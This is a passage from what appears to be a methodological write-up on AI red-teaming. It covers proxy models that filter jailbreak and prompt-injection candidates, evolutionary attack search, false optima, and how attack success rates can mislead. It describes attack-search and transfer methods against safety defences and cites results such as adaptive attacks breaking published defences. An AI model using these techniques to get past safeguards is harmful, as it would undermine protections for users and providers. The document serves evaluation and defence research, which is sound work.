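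An audit that does find working attacks also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If three of the 60 succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 14%. The filter would then have missed between 8 and 111 attacks, and its sensitivity would be between 35% and 88%.

Cronin and Vickers describe the same instability in medical studies. In their example, 40 of 400 patients with a normal scan have a biopsy anyway. The scan's corrected sensitivity is 57% if the biopsies reveal five missed cancers, 87% if they reveal one, and 100% if they reveal none. They also discuss a published study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. Finding a single missed case would have lowered that figure to 70%.

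Measures of ranking are just as unstable. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people with a true AUROC of 0.75, in which doctors examined 10% of the participants, mostly those with high test scores. Over 2,000 repetitions, 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86. When doctors examined 60%, the range narrowed to between 0.71 and 0.79. A tester who relies mainly on candidates that passed the filter to estimate how well a proxy ranks them all should expect similar uncertainty and report a range instead of a single figure.

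The judge's accuracy matters more in an audit than in the rest of the test, because few rejected attacks work. If a judge marks 2% of failed attacks as successes, it will report about one success in 60 trials even when no rejected attack works. A person can easily check the few responses the judge marks as successes, but finding the successes it missed takes longer because someone has to read all the other responses.

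The upper limit also applies only to the pool the tester sampled. As the search continues to evolve, it can produce new kinds of candidates, and the filter's error rate on those could be quite different, so the tester needs to audit later generations too.

### Sampling by type of attack

In the example with encoded prompts, 100 of the 800 rejects are encoded and 40 of those work. A random sample of 60 rejects would include only seven or eight encoded prompts on average. If the tester instead draws 30 encoded and 30 plain rejects, the audit will almost certainly find encoded prompts that work. Even a sample of ten encoded rejects would have a 99% chance of including at least one.

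The tester then has to weight the results. Suppose 12 of the 30 encoded prompts succeed and none of the plain ones do. The raw success rate is 12/60, or 20%, but encoded prompts make up half the sample and only an eighth of the rejects. The correct estimate is

$$\frac{100 \times \frac{12}{30} + 700 \times \frac{0}{30}}{800} = 5\%$$

This is an example of inverse probability weighting, one of the corrections Alonzo describes. It weights each result by the inverse of its chance of entering the sample.

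Sampling by type reduces precision elsewhere. If 30 plain rejects are tested and none succeeds, the upper limit on that group's success rate is about 10%, or as many as 67 missed attacks. To get a limit of 5% for each of ten types, the tester needs about 600 trials, three quarters of all the rejects. It makes more sense to take larger samples from types the proxy is likely to handle badly, such as formats it couldn't read in the check with harmless questions.

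The method also works only if the tester's categories separate the attacks that the proxy handles well from those it doesn't. If the 40 missed attacks share a trait that nobody has labelled, they will be spread across several categories and the audit will have no advantage over simple random sampling. Some of the sample should therefore come from the whole pool, regardless of category.

### Using several unlike proxies

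A second proxy can recover some attacks that the first misses. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* describes two ways of combining medical tests. The "believe the positive" rule counts a patient as positive if either test is positive, while "believe the negative" requires both to be positive.

Suppose a second proxy has the same sensitivity and specificity as the one in the worked table, and the two make their errors independently. The expected results for the same 1,000 candidates are:

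| Filter passes a candidate if | Target calls | Attacks found | Attacks missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one proxy accepts it | 200 | 60 | 40 | 30% |
| Either of two proxies accepts it | 342 | 84 | 16 | 25% |
| Both proxies accept it | 58 | 36 | 64 | 62% |

If the tester accepts a candidate when either proxy accepts it, they find 24 more attacks than with the first proxy alone, but need 142 more target calls and 1,000 more proxy runs. If they used those 142 calls on random candidates that the first proxy rejected, they would find only about seven more attacks. Requiring both proxies to accept a candidate gives the highest precision but misses almost two thirds of the working attacks.

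Real proxies rarely make independent errors. If neither proxy can decode the encoded prompts, the "either" rule still finds only the 60 plain-language attacks, and it may use over 100 more target calls on false passes. Two sizes of the same model, or two models with similar training data, are likely to have this problem. The second proxy should be able to read the formats that the first one can't, which may require a larger and more expensive model.

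Published results for several proxies mostly do not measure recall, the share of working attacks that a filter keeps. In text-to-image testing, *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that prompts accepted by two unlike surrogates got past one safety filter more often than prompts chosen with either surrogate alone. This is a gain in precision. Sabbaghi and colleagues averaged the losses from three proxies, and their attacks succeeded on 36% of goals on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 18% for the best single proxy. That gain must have come from better candidates, because the researchers sent every prompt to the target.

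Averaging proxy scores can also hide useful disagreement. If one proxy scores a candidate highly but two others can't decode it, its average may be too low to pass. To avoid such false rejections, a tester can instead reserve some target calls for each proxy's top candidates. With 200 calls and three proxies, the tester could reserve 60 calls per proxy and use the other 20 on random rejects. This split loses some attacks if one proxy is much better than the others, because fewer of its candidates are tested than if it were used alone. Twenty random trials are also too few to set a useful upper limit on the success rate among the rejects, which could be as high as 14% even if none of the trials succeeded.

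## What happens when prompts evolve against a proxy for many generations

The error rates so far are for a proxy that filters a fixed pool of candidates, where each false rejection loses one attack. If the proxy also determines which candidates become parents, its errors carry over to later generations, as a judge's errors do.

### Sorting a list and choosing parents

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two versions. In the simpler one, a language model writes 1,000 to 10,000 prompts in a single step. A small open model, Llama-3 8B, answers each prompt five times, and the filter keeps only prompts that get five harmful answers. A prompt that gets a harmful answer from Llama half the time passes about 3% of the time, and one that does so nine times in ten passes 59% of the time. The filter is strict, and if it misjudges one prompt, the wording of the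 others doesn't change.

In the other version, high-scoring and low-scoring prompts become training examples for the model that writes the next batch. If the scores come from a proxy, that model learns the proxy's scoring patterns, including its errors.

An evolutionary search depends on its scores in the same way. In the standard algorithm, as Dong and colleagues describe it, fitness determines which candidates become parents and which survive, so a proxy that supplies the fitness scores can distort either choice.

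This is one reason to be careful with favourable transfer results like those of Shukla and colleagues. Their templates were fixed, so the proxy could give a template the wrong weight but couldn't change its text.

### False optima

Jin's *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* defines a false optimum as an optimum of the approximate model that isn't an optimum of the original fitness function. In a safety test that uses a proxy to filter prompts, a false optimum is a prompt that scores best on the proxy but not on the target.

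Suppose requests to the library model are eight words long, and the target answers any request that has the branch, the day and the word "please". The proxy gives one point for the branch, one for the day and two for every "please". The two models mostly agree on ordinary requests, because few people write "please" more than once. Then a mutation adds a second "please", the proxy's score rises, and the children add a third. Eventually "please" replaces the branch and the day, because it scores more than either. The highest-scoring request is "please" repeated eight times, which the target can't answer. The record of the search wouldn't reveal the problem, because the proxy's score rose at every step.

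Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) found that evolutionary search converges to the wrong solution when the approximate model has false optima. Honda Research Institute Europe's *Approximate fitness functions*, a patent on the same framework, describes the experiments. The researchers trained a neural network on 600 points from an earlier search of the Ackley function, a standard test surface that has many dips and is lowest at (0, 0). The points were badly distributed, and the network had a false minimum near (1, −4). A search that used the network as its fitness function settled there.

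Adding 150 random points to the training data removed the false minima from two-dimensional versions of the Ackley function and a second test function. With 12 dimensions, which is far fewer than the number of ways prompts can vary, adding 450 random points to 1,000 others wasn't enough, and the search still converged incorrectly on both functions. The networks fitted their training data well, so a network can match known examples and still be wrong about the points a search visits next.

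### How much of the proxy's gain reaches the target

Even without a false optimum, candidates chosen by a proxy tend to disappoint on the target. Let $P$ and $T$ be a candidate's scores on the proxy and the target, each standardised to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the scores are jointly normal with correlation $r$, then

$$T = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ has a mean of zero and is independent of $P$. Selecting candidates with $P$ above a threshold $c$ raises the average of $P$ but leaves the average of $Z$ at zero. Therefore

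$$E[T \mid P>c] = r\,E[P \mid P>c] = r\,\frac{\varphi(c)}{1-\Phi(c)}$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. With $r = 0.5$, the selected candidates have these averages:

| Kept by proxy score | Mean proxy score | Mean target score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.76 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

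The gap widens as selection becomes stricter, but the target score still rises. A strict one-off filter therefore overstates how good its candidates are without making them worse. However, it is inefficient at finding the best ones. To match the average target score of the top 10% chosen by target score, a tester would have to keep only about one candidate in 1,700 by proxy score.

Over many generations, the result depends on whether $r$ holds up. Suppose each generation keeps the top 10% by proxy score, the children match their parents' average on both models, and mutation restores the original spread. If $r$ stays at 0.5, ten generations raise the average by 17.6 standard deviations on the proxy and 8.8 on the target. If $r$ starts at 0.5 and drops by 0.1 each generation, the search goes differently:

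| Generation | $r$ | Mean proxy score | Mean target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 8.8 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 2.6 |
| 8 | −0.2 | 14.0 | 2.1 |

By the eighth generation, the target score has fallen back to its third-generation level while the proxy score has more than doubled, so a tester who saw only the proxy score would pick the last generation.

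### Why the correlation may fall

Part of the fall in correlation occurs because selection removes candidates with low proxy scores, leaving a group whose proxy scores vary less than the original population's. With $r = 0.5$ overall, the correlation among the top 10% by proxy score is only about 0.23. Mutation widens the range again, but a search that makes small changes to its best prompts will spend most of its time in a narrow range of high scores. RedDarwin's rank correlation on MiniMax M3 dropped similarly when only the evolved methods were included.

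The search may also move away from the kind of text on which the two models agree. Models trained on similar writing should respond similarly to ordinary sentences. But their training does little to determine how they respond to a string of mixed word fragments, or to a request with eight "pleases", so their responses could differ for almost any reason. Angell and colleagues predicted transfer using a similarity score based on harmless prompts, so two models could score high on it and still respond differently to the text that a long search produces.

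Selection on proxy scores spreads traits that raise the score only on the proxy, as well as traits that raise it on both models. Once most candidates share the traits that work on both models, the remaining differences in proxy score come increasingly from quirks of the proxy. How quickly this happens with jailbreak prompts is an open question, because measuring it would require sending samples from successive generations to the target and computing $r$ for each generation.

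### How accurate does a proxy have to be?

Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025), in *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*, tested this on numerical problems, using an artificial proxy whose accuracy they could set. It compared two candidates by computing the correct answer and then reversing it with a fixed probability. An accuracy of 0.5 was therefore equivalent to random guessing, while 1.0 meant the proxy was always right. They didn't count the true scores used to simulate the proxy towards the search's budget.

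They compared three ways of using the proxy:

- In pre-selection, a child gets a true evaluation only if the proxy expects it to beat its parent, and it replaces the parent only if its true score is better.
- Under the individual-based strategy, the proxy ranks the candidates and the best half of a generation's number get true evaluations. The others can still survive on their predicted rank.
- Under the generation-based strategy, the population evolves for 30 generations on the proxy alone, and then only the candidate it ranks highest gets a true evaluation.

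Pre-selection resembles a pass/fail gate that breeds only from candidates with target scores. The generation-based strategy is a proxy-only search with an occasional check.

Hanawa and colleagues ran each strategy at accuracies of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 on six standard test functions. Two of the functions had a single optimum, two had many, and two combined both kinds. Each search had a population of 40 and a budget of 2,000 true evaluations, and the researchers averaged 21 runs. They tested versions with 10 and 30 variables and found similar trends. These are the results for 30 variables:

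| Strategy | Accuracy of 0.5 | Higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selection | About the same as no proxy | Kept improving up to 1.0 |
| Individual-based | About the same as no proxy, or better | Little change above about 0.7 |
| Generation-based | Worse than no proxy on five of six functions | Much better from 0.6, with little change above about 0.8 |

Pre-selection with a useless proxy does no harm because the discarded children don't use any of the budget. The search evaluates a random selection of children instead of all of them. Thirty generations of random selection, however, replace a good population with an arbitrary one. On three functions, the generation-based search with a useless proxy was ahead of the search without one for the first 200 to 300 true evaluations, then fell behind. A short trial could therefore make a useless proxy look helpful.

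The ranking of the strategies changed when the proxy was even slightly better than chance. Hanawa and colleagues, who tested accuracies in steps of 0.01 near the crossover points, recommend the individual-based strategy from 0.50 to 0.56, proxy-only generations from 0.57 to 0.99, and pre-selection only at 1.0. These recommendations have exceptions, including one function on which pre-selection was better at most accuracies above 0.9. A perfect proxy also wasn't always best under the strategies that let unevaluated candidates survive. The researchers suggest that occasional errors keep the population more varied.

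Accuracy in this sense is the chance that the proxy puts a pair of candidates in the right order. For jointly normal scores, it is related to the correlation by

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.5 gives an accuracy of about 0.67, and the threshold of 0.57 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.22. A tester who followed the recommendation literally could therefore evolve prompts for 30 generations at a time against a rather poor proxy.

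### Why language models are a harder case

The recommendation shouldn't carry over directly, mainly because the artificial proxy's errors were random. Each comparison was independent, so a bad candidate that won one by luck would probably lose a later one. At an accuracy of 0.6, a worse candidate has a 40% chance of beating a better one, but only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so ten times in a row. Long proxy-only phases gave these errors time to cancel out.

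Averaging doesn't remove a real proxy's error. Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, distinguish noisy fitness functions from approximate ones on this basis. Averaging repeated trials reduces noise, but an approximate model, once built, makes the same error every time, and only the true fitness function can correct it. In the library example, the request with more "pleases" wins all ten comparisons because the same error recurs in each one.

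A proxy language model that samples its words has both random and systematic error. Sampling five answers from Llama-3 8B, as *Jailbreak-Zero* does, protects well against a lucky response but not against a weakness that Llama has and the target doesn't.

Average accuracy is a poor guide when a proxy's errors are systematic. A proxy could order 90% of pairs correctly and still always rank one useless kind of prompt too high, and a long search is likely to find that kind. A proxy with 60% accuracy and random errors might then give better results. Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge that they held accuracy constant over time and across the search space. They expect it to improve during a real search, because engineers normally refit their approximate models with each new true score. A ready-made language model isn't corrected this way unless the tester trains it, and training the proxy in PAL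 had mixed results.

The numerical experiments also didn't count proxy evaluations toward the budget of 2,000 true evaluations. With 30 variables, the starting sample used 150 of these. The remaining 1,850 allowed about 46 generations without a proxy, 92 under the individual-based strategy, and 55,500 under the generation-based strategy, which produced over two million children. The comparison would be much less favourable to the generation-based strategy if a tester had to run a language model for each child, and part of that strategy's advantage must have come from the extra generations.

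Small changes affect text differently from numbers. Hanawa and colleagues' crossover mixes the parents' numerical values, so many children lie near or between them. A child prompt can lose a single word, and if a refusal depended on that word, the model may no longer refuse.

The closest evidence from language models is less encouraging than the numerical results. Hayase and colleagues' search failed completely when it used only the proxy, although the same proxy was useful when the target model scored the candidates at every step. Their task was harder than jailbreaking, so the result probably overstates how much a jailbreak search would lose by relying on the proxy alone.

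### Evolution control

The usual protection against false optima is evolution control, also called model management, which scores some candidates on the true fitness function throughout the search. Jin describes individual-based control, which scores part of each generation this way, and generation-based control, which scores whole generations at intervals. In a safety test, each true score requires trying a prompt on the target model.

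The Honda patent suggests how many true scores a search may need. In its tests, each generation had 12 children, three of which became parents, and the researchers averaged ten runs. On the 12-dimensional Ackley function, the search converged only when at least nine of the 12 children, chosen at random, had true scores. Giving true scores to the children that the proxy ranked highest worked much better, and apparently about eight were enough to reach a near-optimum. When the researchers also retrained the proxy on the new scores, about half the children were enough.

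Jin and Branke report a similar figure: searches consistently converged correctly when more than 50% of evaluations used the true function. In another study they cite, 30% was usually enough when a clustering method chose the candidates. A 50% rule would only halve the target calls per generation, whereas PAL's filter avoids three quarters of them and GCQ's nearly all. These filters can skip more calls because only candidates with target scores become parents. In the searches behind the 50% figure, a candidate could also become a parent based on its proxy score alone.

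#### Which candidates to send

Choosing the candidates the proxy scores highest for true evaluation makes sense if the proxy is better than random guessing, but it tests the proxy only on those candidates. *Design Mining Interacting Wind Turbines* (Preen and Bull, 2014) cites an earlier study by Bull in which evaluating both the best candidates and some random ones worked significantly better than evaluating either group alone. In the 2014 paper, a true evaluation meant 3D-printing a small turbine, which took about 30 minutes, and testing it in front of a fan. Random candidates can also reveal false rejections, as in the audits described earlier.

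Another option is to send the target the candidates for which the proxy's prediction is least certain. A language model's response doesn't include an estimate of how well it predicts another model's, but a prompt's distance from those the target has already answered can serve as a rough measure of uncertainty. The clustering method similarly groups like candidates and tests the one nearest the centre of each group. With prompts, this would keep 50 near-copies of a false optimum from using up 50 target calls.

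#### How often to check

Suppose a tester can make 400 calls to the target and each generation has 20 children. The budget allows:

- 20 generations if every child goes to the target
- 40 if half do
- 80 if the proxy's best four and one random child do
- 200 if a full generation goes to the target every tenth time

Gabor and Altmann (2019), in *Benchmarking Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Recommender Systems*, varied the interval between true evaluations from 1 to 64 rounds of search on the proxy. They used three two-dimensional test functions and repeated each setup ten times. Shorter intervals lowered the risk of false optima, but longer ones helped when the proxy suited the function, as a simple polynomial did on one of the three. Sending more candidates to each true evaluation generally helped too, especially with short intervals.

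Theory offers less guidance than it seems to. Kramer, in *Linear Evaluation Complexity of Surrogate-Assisted (1 + 1)-EA on OneMax*, analysed a search that tries to turn a string of *n* bits into all 1s, much like the first library example with more features. The search has one parent and one child at a time. Without a proxy it needs roughly $en\ln n$ true evaluations. With a proxy of constant accuracy $\gamma$ and one true evaluation every $k$ steps, the number becomes

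$$\frac{1}{\gamma k}\,en\ln n$$

If $k$ grows in proportion to $\log n$, the total grows in proportion to $n$. In simulations, a proxy with 0.9 accuracy reduced true evaluations from 456 to 132 for 50 bits and from 28,831 to 4,971 for 1,600 bits. The paper describes these reductions as more than tenfold, but they are factors of 3.4 and 5.8.

The formula gives no reason to stop increasing $k$ at $\log n$, since doubling $k$ always halves the number of true evaluations. In the proof, a wrong prediction only delays an improvement and never replaces a good string with a worse one. The model therefore leaves out the damage that checks are meant to prevent, and can't be used to determine how often a tester needs to check. Bhattacharya (2013), in *Evolutionary Approaches to Expensive Optimisation*, considered the best share of true evaluations unclear, and the experiments above have not produced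 a general rule.

A fixed interval has a further weakness, because the proxy's accuracy can change during the search. The Honda patent describes an earlier system that checked the best candidate every 50 generations and was still misled on complex problems. Its own framework sets the number of checked generations, $\eta$, in each cycle from the latest error. A linear version of the rule is

$$\eta = \eta_{\min} + \left\lfloor \frac{E}{E_{\max}}\,(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min}) \right\rfloor$$

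where $E$ is the proxy's error in the last checked generations and $E_{\max}$ is the largest error allowed. In a cycle of ten generations, with a minimum of one check and a maximum of eight, an error half the allowed size leads to four checks.

For prompts, $E$ should measure disagreement about ranking, because raw scores from two language models aren't on the same scale. The estimate from one check will be rough. If a checked generation has 20 prompts and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77, so a tester should combine several checks before lengthening the interval between them. If the target refuses all 20 prompts in the same words, the check gives no ranking.

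*Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Algorithm for Wrapper Feature Selection* (Altarabichi, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2021) uses periodic checks of the true score to decide when to abandon a proxy. Its search selects features for a machine-learning model, and its proxies are versions of that model trained on part of the data. Every few generations, the search scores its best candidate on the full data. If that score has stopped improving, the search moves to a more accurate proxy, and it eventually uses the full data for all scoring. Across 14 datasets, it reached near-optimal solutions three times faster on average than a search without proxies. A red-teamer could similarly move from a small local model to a larger one and then to the target.

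The stopping signal is harder to detect in a jailbreak test, where one trial may return only success or failure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 50% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 93 trials before the fall and 93 after it. If the target's log-probabilities or graded responses are available, they can reveal a decline with fewer calls.

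When they aren't, it is safer to let only target-tested candidates become parents, as PAL does. A poor proxy then wastes calls, but the prompts it scores highly can't become parents unless they also do well on the target. This rule doesn't protect candidates that the proxy wrongly rejects, such as encoded prompts it can't decode, so the search never develops that kind of attack. Reserving a few places in every generation for randomly chosen children gives those prompts some chance of becoming parents.

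## What a success rate shows after filtering

The test ends with a set of attempts on the target, no matter how the tester uses the proxy. The ASR depends on what the tester divides the number of successes by.

### One experiment, four rates

In the earlier worked example, the filter passed 200 of 1,000 candidates, and 60 of those succeeded on the target. Suppose the search wrote 20 candidates for each of 50 harmful goals, the 200 that passed cover 40 of the goals, and the 60 successes cover 24.

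| Successes divided by | ASR | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates (60 of 1,000) | 6% | What share of the candidates did the test confirm as jailbreaks? |
| Candidates that passed (60 of 200) | 30% | How often does a call to the target find a jailbreak? |
| All goals (24 of 50) | 48% | For what share of goals did the test find at least one jailbreak? |
| Goals with a candidate that passed (24 of 40) | 60% | When the target received any attempt for a goal, how often did at least one work? |

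The 6% counts all 800 rejects as failures, although nobody tried them. In that example, 40 of them would have worked, so the true rate was 10%. The 48% also counts ten goals as failures even though the target never received a prompt for them.

These rates can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the tester loosens the filter so that it passes 400 candidates, of which 80 succeed. The ASR per passed candidate falls from 30% to 20%, while the ASR per generated candidate rises from 6% to 8%. If the tester had changed the filter between testing two versions of a model, someone could mistake either shift for a change in the model.

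### When two success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an ASR as an estimate of a quantity called the estimand, such as the chance that a certain kind of attacker gets harmful help with a certain kind of request. Comparing two ASRs makes sense if their estimands are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each ASR measures its estimand accurately (measurement validity).

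In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared two attacks on Llama-2-13b-chat. GCG, the gradient-based attack, succeeded on 31% of goals. Their own method, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings, succeeded on 89%. But GCG got one response per goal, after 500 optimisation steps, while the other method sampled 392 responses per goal and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which GCG would succeed on a goal if any of 392 suffixes from its run worked.

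Repetition alone can produce a high ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama-2-7b-chat 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study, without any jailbreak. They generated 50 responses per request with very random sampling, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the original study, the best of the 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on this model and most of the others reached less than 60%, though the two studies used different judges.

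Part of that 83% probably arose simply because many of the requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Answering such requests isn't a safety failure, so the ASR isn't a valid measurement of safety. Differences in judge error between models also undermine its validity.

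### Two models and one proxy

A proxy filter can make a comparison of two models misleading even if the tester uses the same prompts, judge and number of attempts for both. Suppose models A and B are equally easy to jailbreak, so that 100 of 1,000 candidates would succeed on each. The proxy resembles A but not B. Its filter passes 200 candidates, including 60 of the 100 that work on A and 25 of the 100 that work on B. A random selection of 200 would include about 20 of each. The ASR by attempt is 30% for A and 12.5% for B, so B looks more than twice as safe.

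Let $\alpha_M$ be the share of all candidates that would succeed on model $M$, $s_M$ the filter's sensitivity on that model, and $f$ the share of candidates that pass. Then

$$\text{ASR}_M = \frac{\alpha_M\, s_M}{f}$$

Since $f$ is the same for both models, any difference in sensitivity directly affects the comparison. Here the sensitivity is 60% for A and 25% for B. Even if B were twice as easy to jailbreak as A, its ASR would be 25%, and it would still look safer than A.

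The figures measure only how exposed each model is to an attacker who filters prompts on this particular proxy. Chouldechova and colleagues' framework allows for this, because it includes the model used to build the attacks among the conditions that define the estimand. To compare the models more generally, the tester could send both the same random sample of unfiltered candidates, or audit the rejects on each model and estimate $\alpha_M$ from the results. Choosing a separate proxy for each model wouldn't be enough, since the two filters would probably differ in sensitivity too.

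### Lucky successes

The same prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*. They used GPT-4o to write 384 attacks, simulate the target application and judge the results, and they ran each attack 50 times. Many of the attacks had success rates near zero, while others worked much more often. A single try doesn't reliably separate the two kinds, because a weak attack sometimes succeeds and a strong one sometimes fails.

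One try per attack still gives an unbiased average. The trouble starts when a tester repeats attempts until something works, or saves the successes and treats them as reliable. Suppose 200 candidates reach the target. Of these, 180 are weak and succeed on 5% of tries, while 20 are strong and succeed on 80%. The expected results are:

| | One try each | Up to ten tries each |
|---|---|---|
| Weak prompts counted as successes | 9 | 72 |
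| Strong prompts counted as successes | 16 | 20 |
| ASR by prompt | 12.5% | 46% |
| Saved prompts that work again on one more try | 53% | 21% |

The 46% is a fair estimate of the share of prompts that would work at least once in ten tries, but it is nearly four times the average success rate per try.

Lucky successes can also make a repair look effective when it did nothing. If developers rerun the 25 successful prompts from the single-try test on the same model, only about 13 will succeed again. If they see the same drop after an attempted repair, they could easily credit the repair with halving the ASR. To avoid this, they can run the saved prompts several more times on both the old and the new model and compare only the new runs.

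Repeated trials can also improve the search. Freenor and colleagues gave a language model pairs of similar attacks with very different success rates, and the model used them to improve the instructions for writing attacks. The new instructions produced stronger attacks than instructions based on pairs whose results differed on a single try.

However, the full set of trials took 19,200 runs, and even 50 runs per attack leave a lot of uncertainty about its success rate. If an attack succeeds 25 times out of 50, the 95% interval is about 37% to 63%.

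### What a low rate leaves open

A single correctly judged success on the target proves that the target has a fault, whichever model filtered the prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof", and their objections to comparing attack success rates mostly don't apply to it. Failed attacks can't prove that a model is safe, because a tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

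Chao and colleagues made a related point about defences in 2024. If testers find attacks on an undefended model and reuse them on a defended one, the result is only a lower bound on the worst-case ASR. The same is true of attacks that a proxy selects. Let $S$ be the candidates that passed the filter, $C$ all the candidates, and $X$ every prompt an attacker could write. If $G$ is the share of goals for which at least one prompt in a set would succeed, then

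$$G(S) \le G(C) \le G(X)$$

The lower bound holds for the ASR by goal but not for the ASR by attempt, because a useful filter raises the ASR by attempt. In the worked example, it rises from 10% to 30%.

The bound can be very loose. In Chao and colleagues' 2024 tests, GCG suffixes found on the open model Vicuna succeeded on 4% of goals on GPT-4. A random search that started from a hand-written template and queried GPT-4 itself succeeded on 78%. Even with full access to the target, an attack can have a low ASR. On Llama 2, GCG used the model's gradients and succeeded on 3% of goals, while the random search succeeded on 90%.

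Stronger evidence comes from attacks adapted to a particular system. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported ASRs near zero, usually against fixed prompts or general-purpose attacks. With attacks adapted to each defence, most ASRs were above 90%. An evolutionary search in which a language model wrote the mutations raised the ASR for the injection-resistant model Meta SecAlign from 2% to 96%.

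A search on a proxy can't adapt to a defence that the proxy lacks. If only the target has a detector, for example, the search doesn't select for prompts that the detector misses. Even the searches that were adapted to the defences missed attacks. On a selected group of scenarios, the evolutionary search succeeded in 69%, while the participants in a human red-teaming competition collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

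Shi and colleagues tested 1,799 prompts containing injections tuned on Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate (ASR) was 92% on that model but only 18% when the prompts were transferred to Gemini 2.5. When they tuned new attacks on Gemini 2.5 itself, the ASR reached 94.6% in one scenario. They write that without these further attacks they would have overestimated the newer model's robustness.

However, the 18% and the 94.6% aren't directly comparable, because the 18% is an average over a large set of stored attacks, while the 94.6% is the success rate of the single best attack across many conversations. A better comparison uses attacks tuned separately on each model. Over six combinations of attack and scenario, the ASR was 47 percentage points lower on average for Gemini 2.5. The newer model was more robust, but much less consistently than the results from the stored attacks suggested.

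Attacks adapted to a defence weren't always stronger. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks against each of eight defences for Gemini 2.0. In eight of these 24 cases, injections tuned on the undefended model did better than those tuned on the defended one. The researchers suspect that some defences give the search noisy feedback without making the model much safer. A tester with enough resources should therefore try both kinds of injection.

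*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) reports similarly varied results for a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. GPT-Red is an attacker that OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections. On stored attacks from a 2025 competition between human red-teamers, GPT-5.6 had an ASR of zero. When GPT-Red attacked it in the same scenarios, with direct access, the ASR was below 4%. On the hardest sets of held-out attacks and tasks, the ASR ranged from 11% to just under 50%.

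### Training on the results

Developers also train their models on successful attacks, so errors in selecting the attacks can affect the next version. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained classifiers to block harmful inputs and outputs for Anthropic's Claude models, partly on data from automated red-teaming. When they included every attack that had produced a harmful response, the classifiers blocked too many harmless requests. Many of the attacks hadn't obtained an answer to the original question, and training on these loosely relevant ones lowered the classifiers' performance in automated tests.

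They then kept an attack only if the response overlapped enough with the answer from a helpful-only model, one trained to help but not to refuse. They also added about as many harmless questions on the same topics. The overlap filter uses the attacked system's own response, so it can remove false successes without relying on a proxy's prediction. Its main risk is discarding attacks whose answers are harmful but unlike the helpful-only model's.

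The finished classifiers reduced the attack success rate on held-out jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%, while the refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. The filter probably contributed little to these changes, because the automated attacks and their matching harmless questions generally made up less than 2% of the training data.

Sharma and colleagues also used a proxy filter in the test behind those two ASRs, removing attempts that failed to get a harmful response from a helpful-only model. Such a model rarely refuses, so a failure usually means the attempt garbled the request. Filtering raises the per-attempt ASR, but it shouldn't distort the comparison much, because both systems used the same Claude model and differed only in the classifiers.

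OpenAI instead trained GPT-Red directly against the models it was meant to attack, without using success on a proxy to select attacks. The attacker could query a defending model, revise its attack and try again, while the defenders trained to resist it. In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker but not the defender, it did well mainly against that defender. Training with many defenders made the attacks more varied.

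This approach needs access to the models during training and about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, which rules it out for most outside testers. A model may also learn to resist only one attacker's usual methods. As a partial check, Wallace and colleagues ran attacks several times, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injections, so the results may not fully carry over to jailbreaks.

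Training on attacks selected by a proxy would take far less compute, but the model would not be trained on the kinds of prompt that the proxy rejects. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that this matters, since all three defences they tested that relied on training against existing attacks failed against adapted ones.

### The case for filtering

Without filtering, many testers could realistically run only a much smaller test. Running 384 attacks 50 times each takes 19,200 calls to the target. If a filter passes a fifth of the attacks, the same number of repeats takes about 3,850 calls. The tester can use the saved calls to audit rejected attacks, adapt attacks to the target, or repeat the whole test on each new version of a model.

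Filtering also keeps most of the harmful prompts on the tester's own machines. In the worked example, a live service receives 200 of them instead of 1,000. The provider is then less likely to suspend the account, and the service generates and stores a smaller amount of harmful text.

Developers who want faults to repair may accept missing some attacks, since the filter in the worked example yields three times as many jailbreaks per call as random choice. But they would need much more information before using the 30% ASR to claim that the model was safer than a competitor's.

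### What a report has to state

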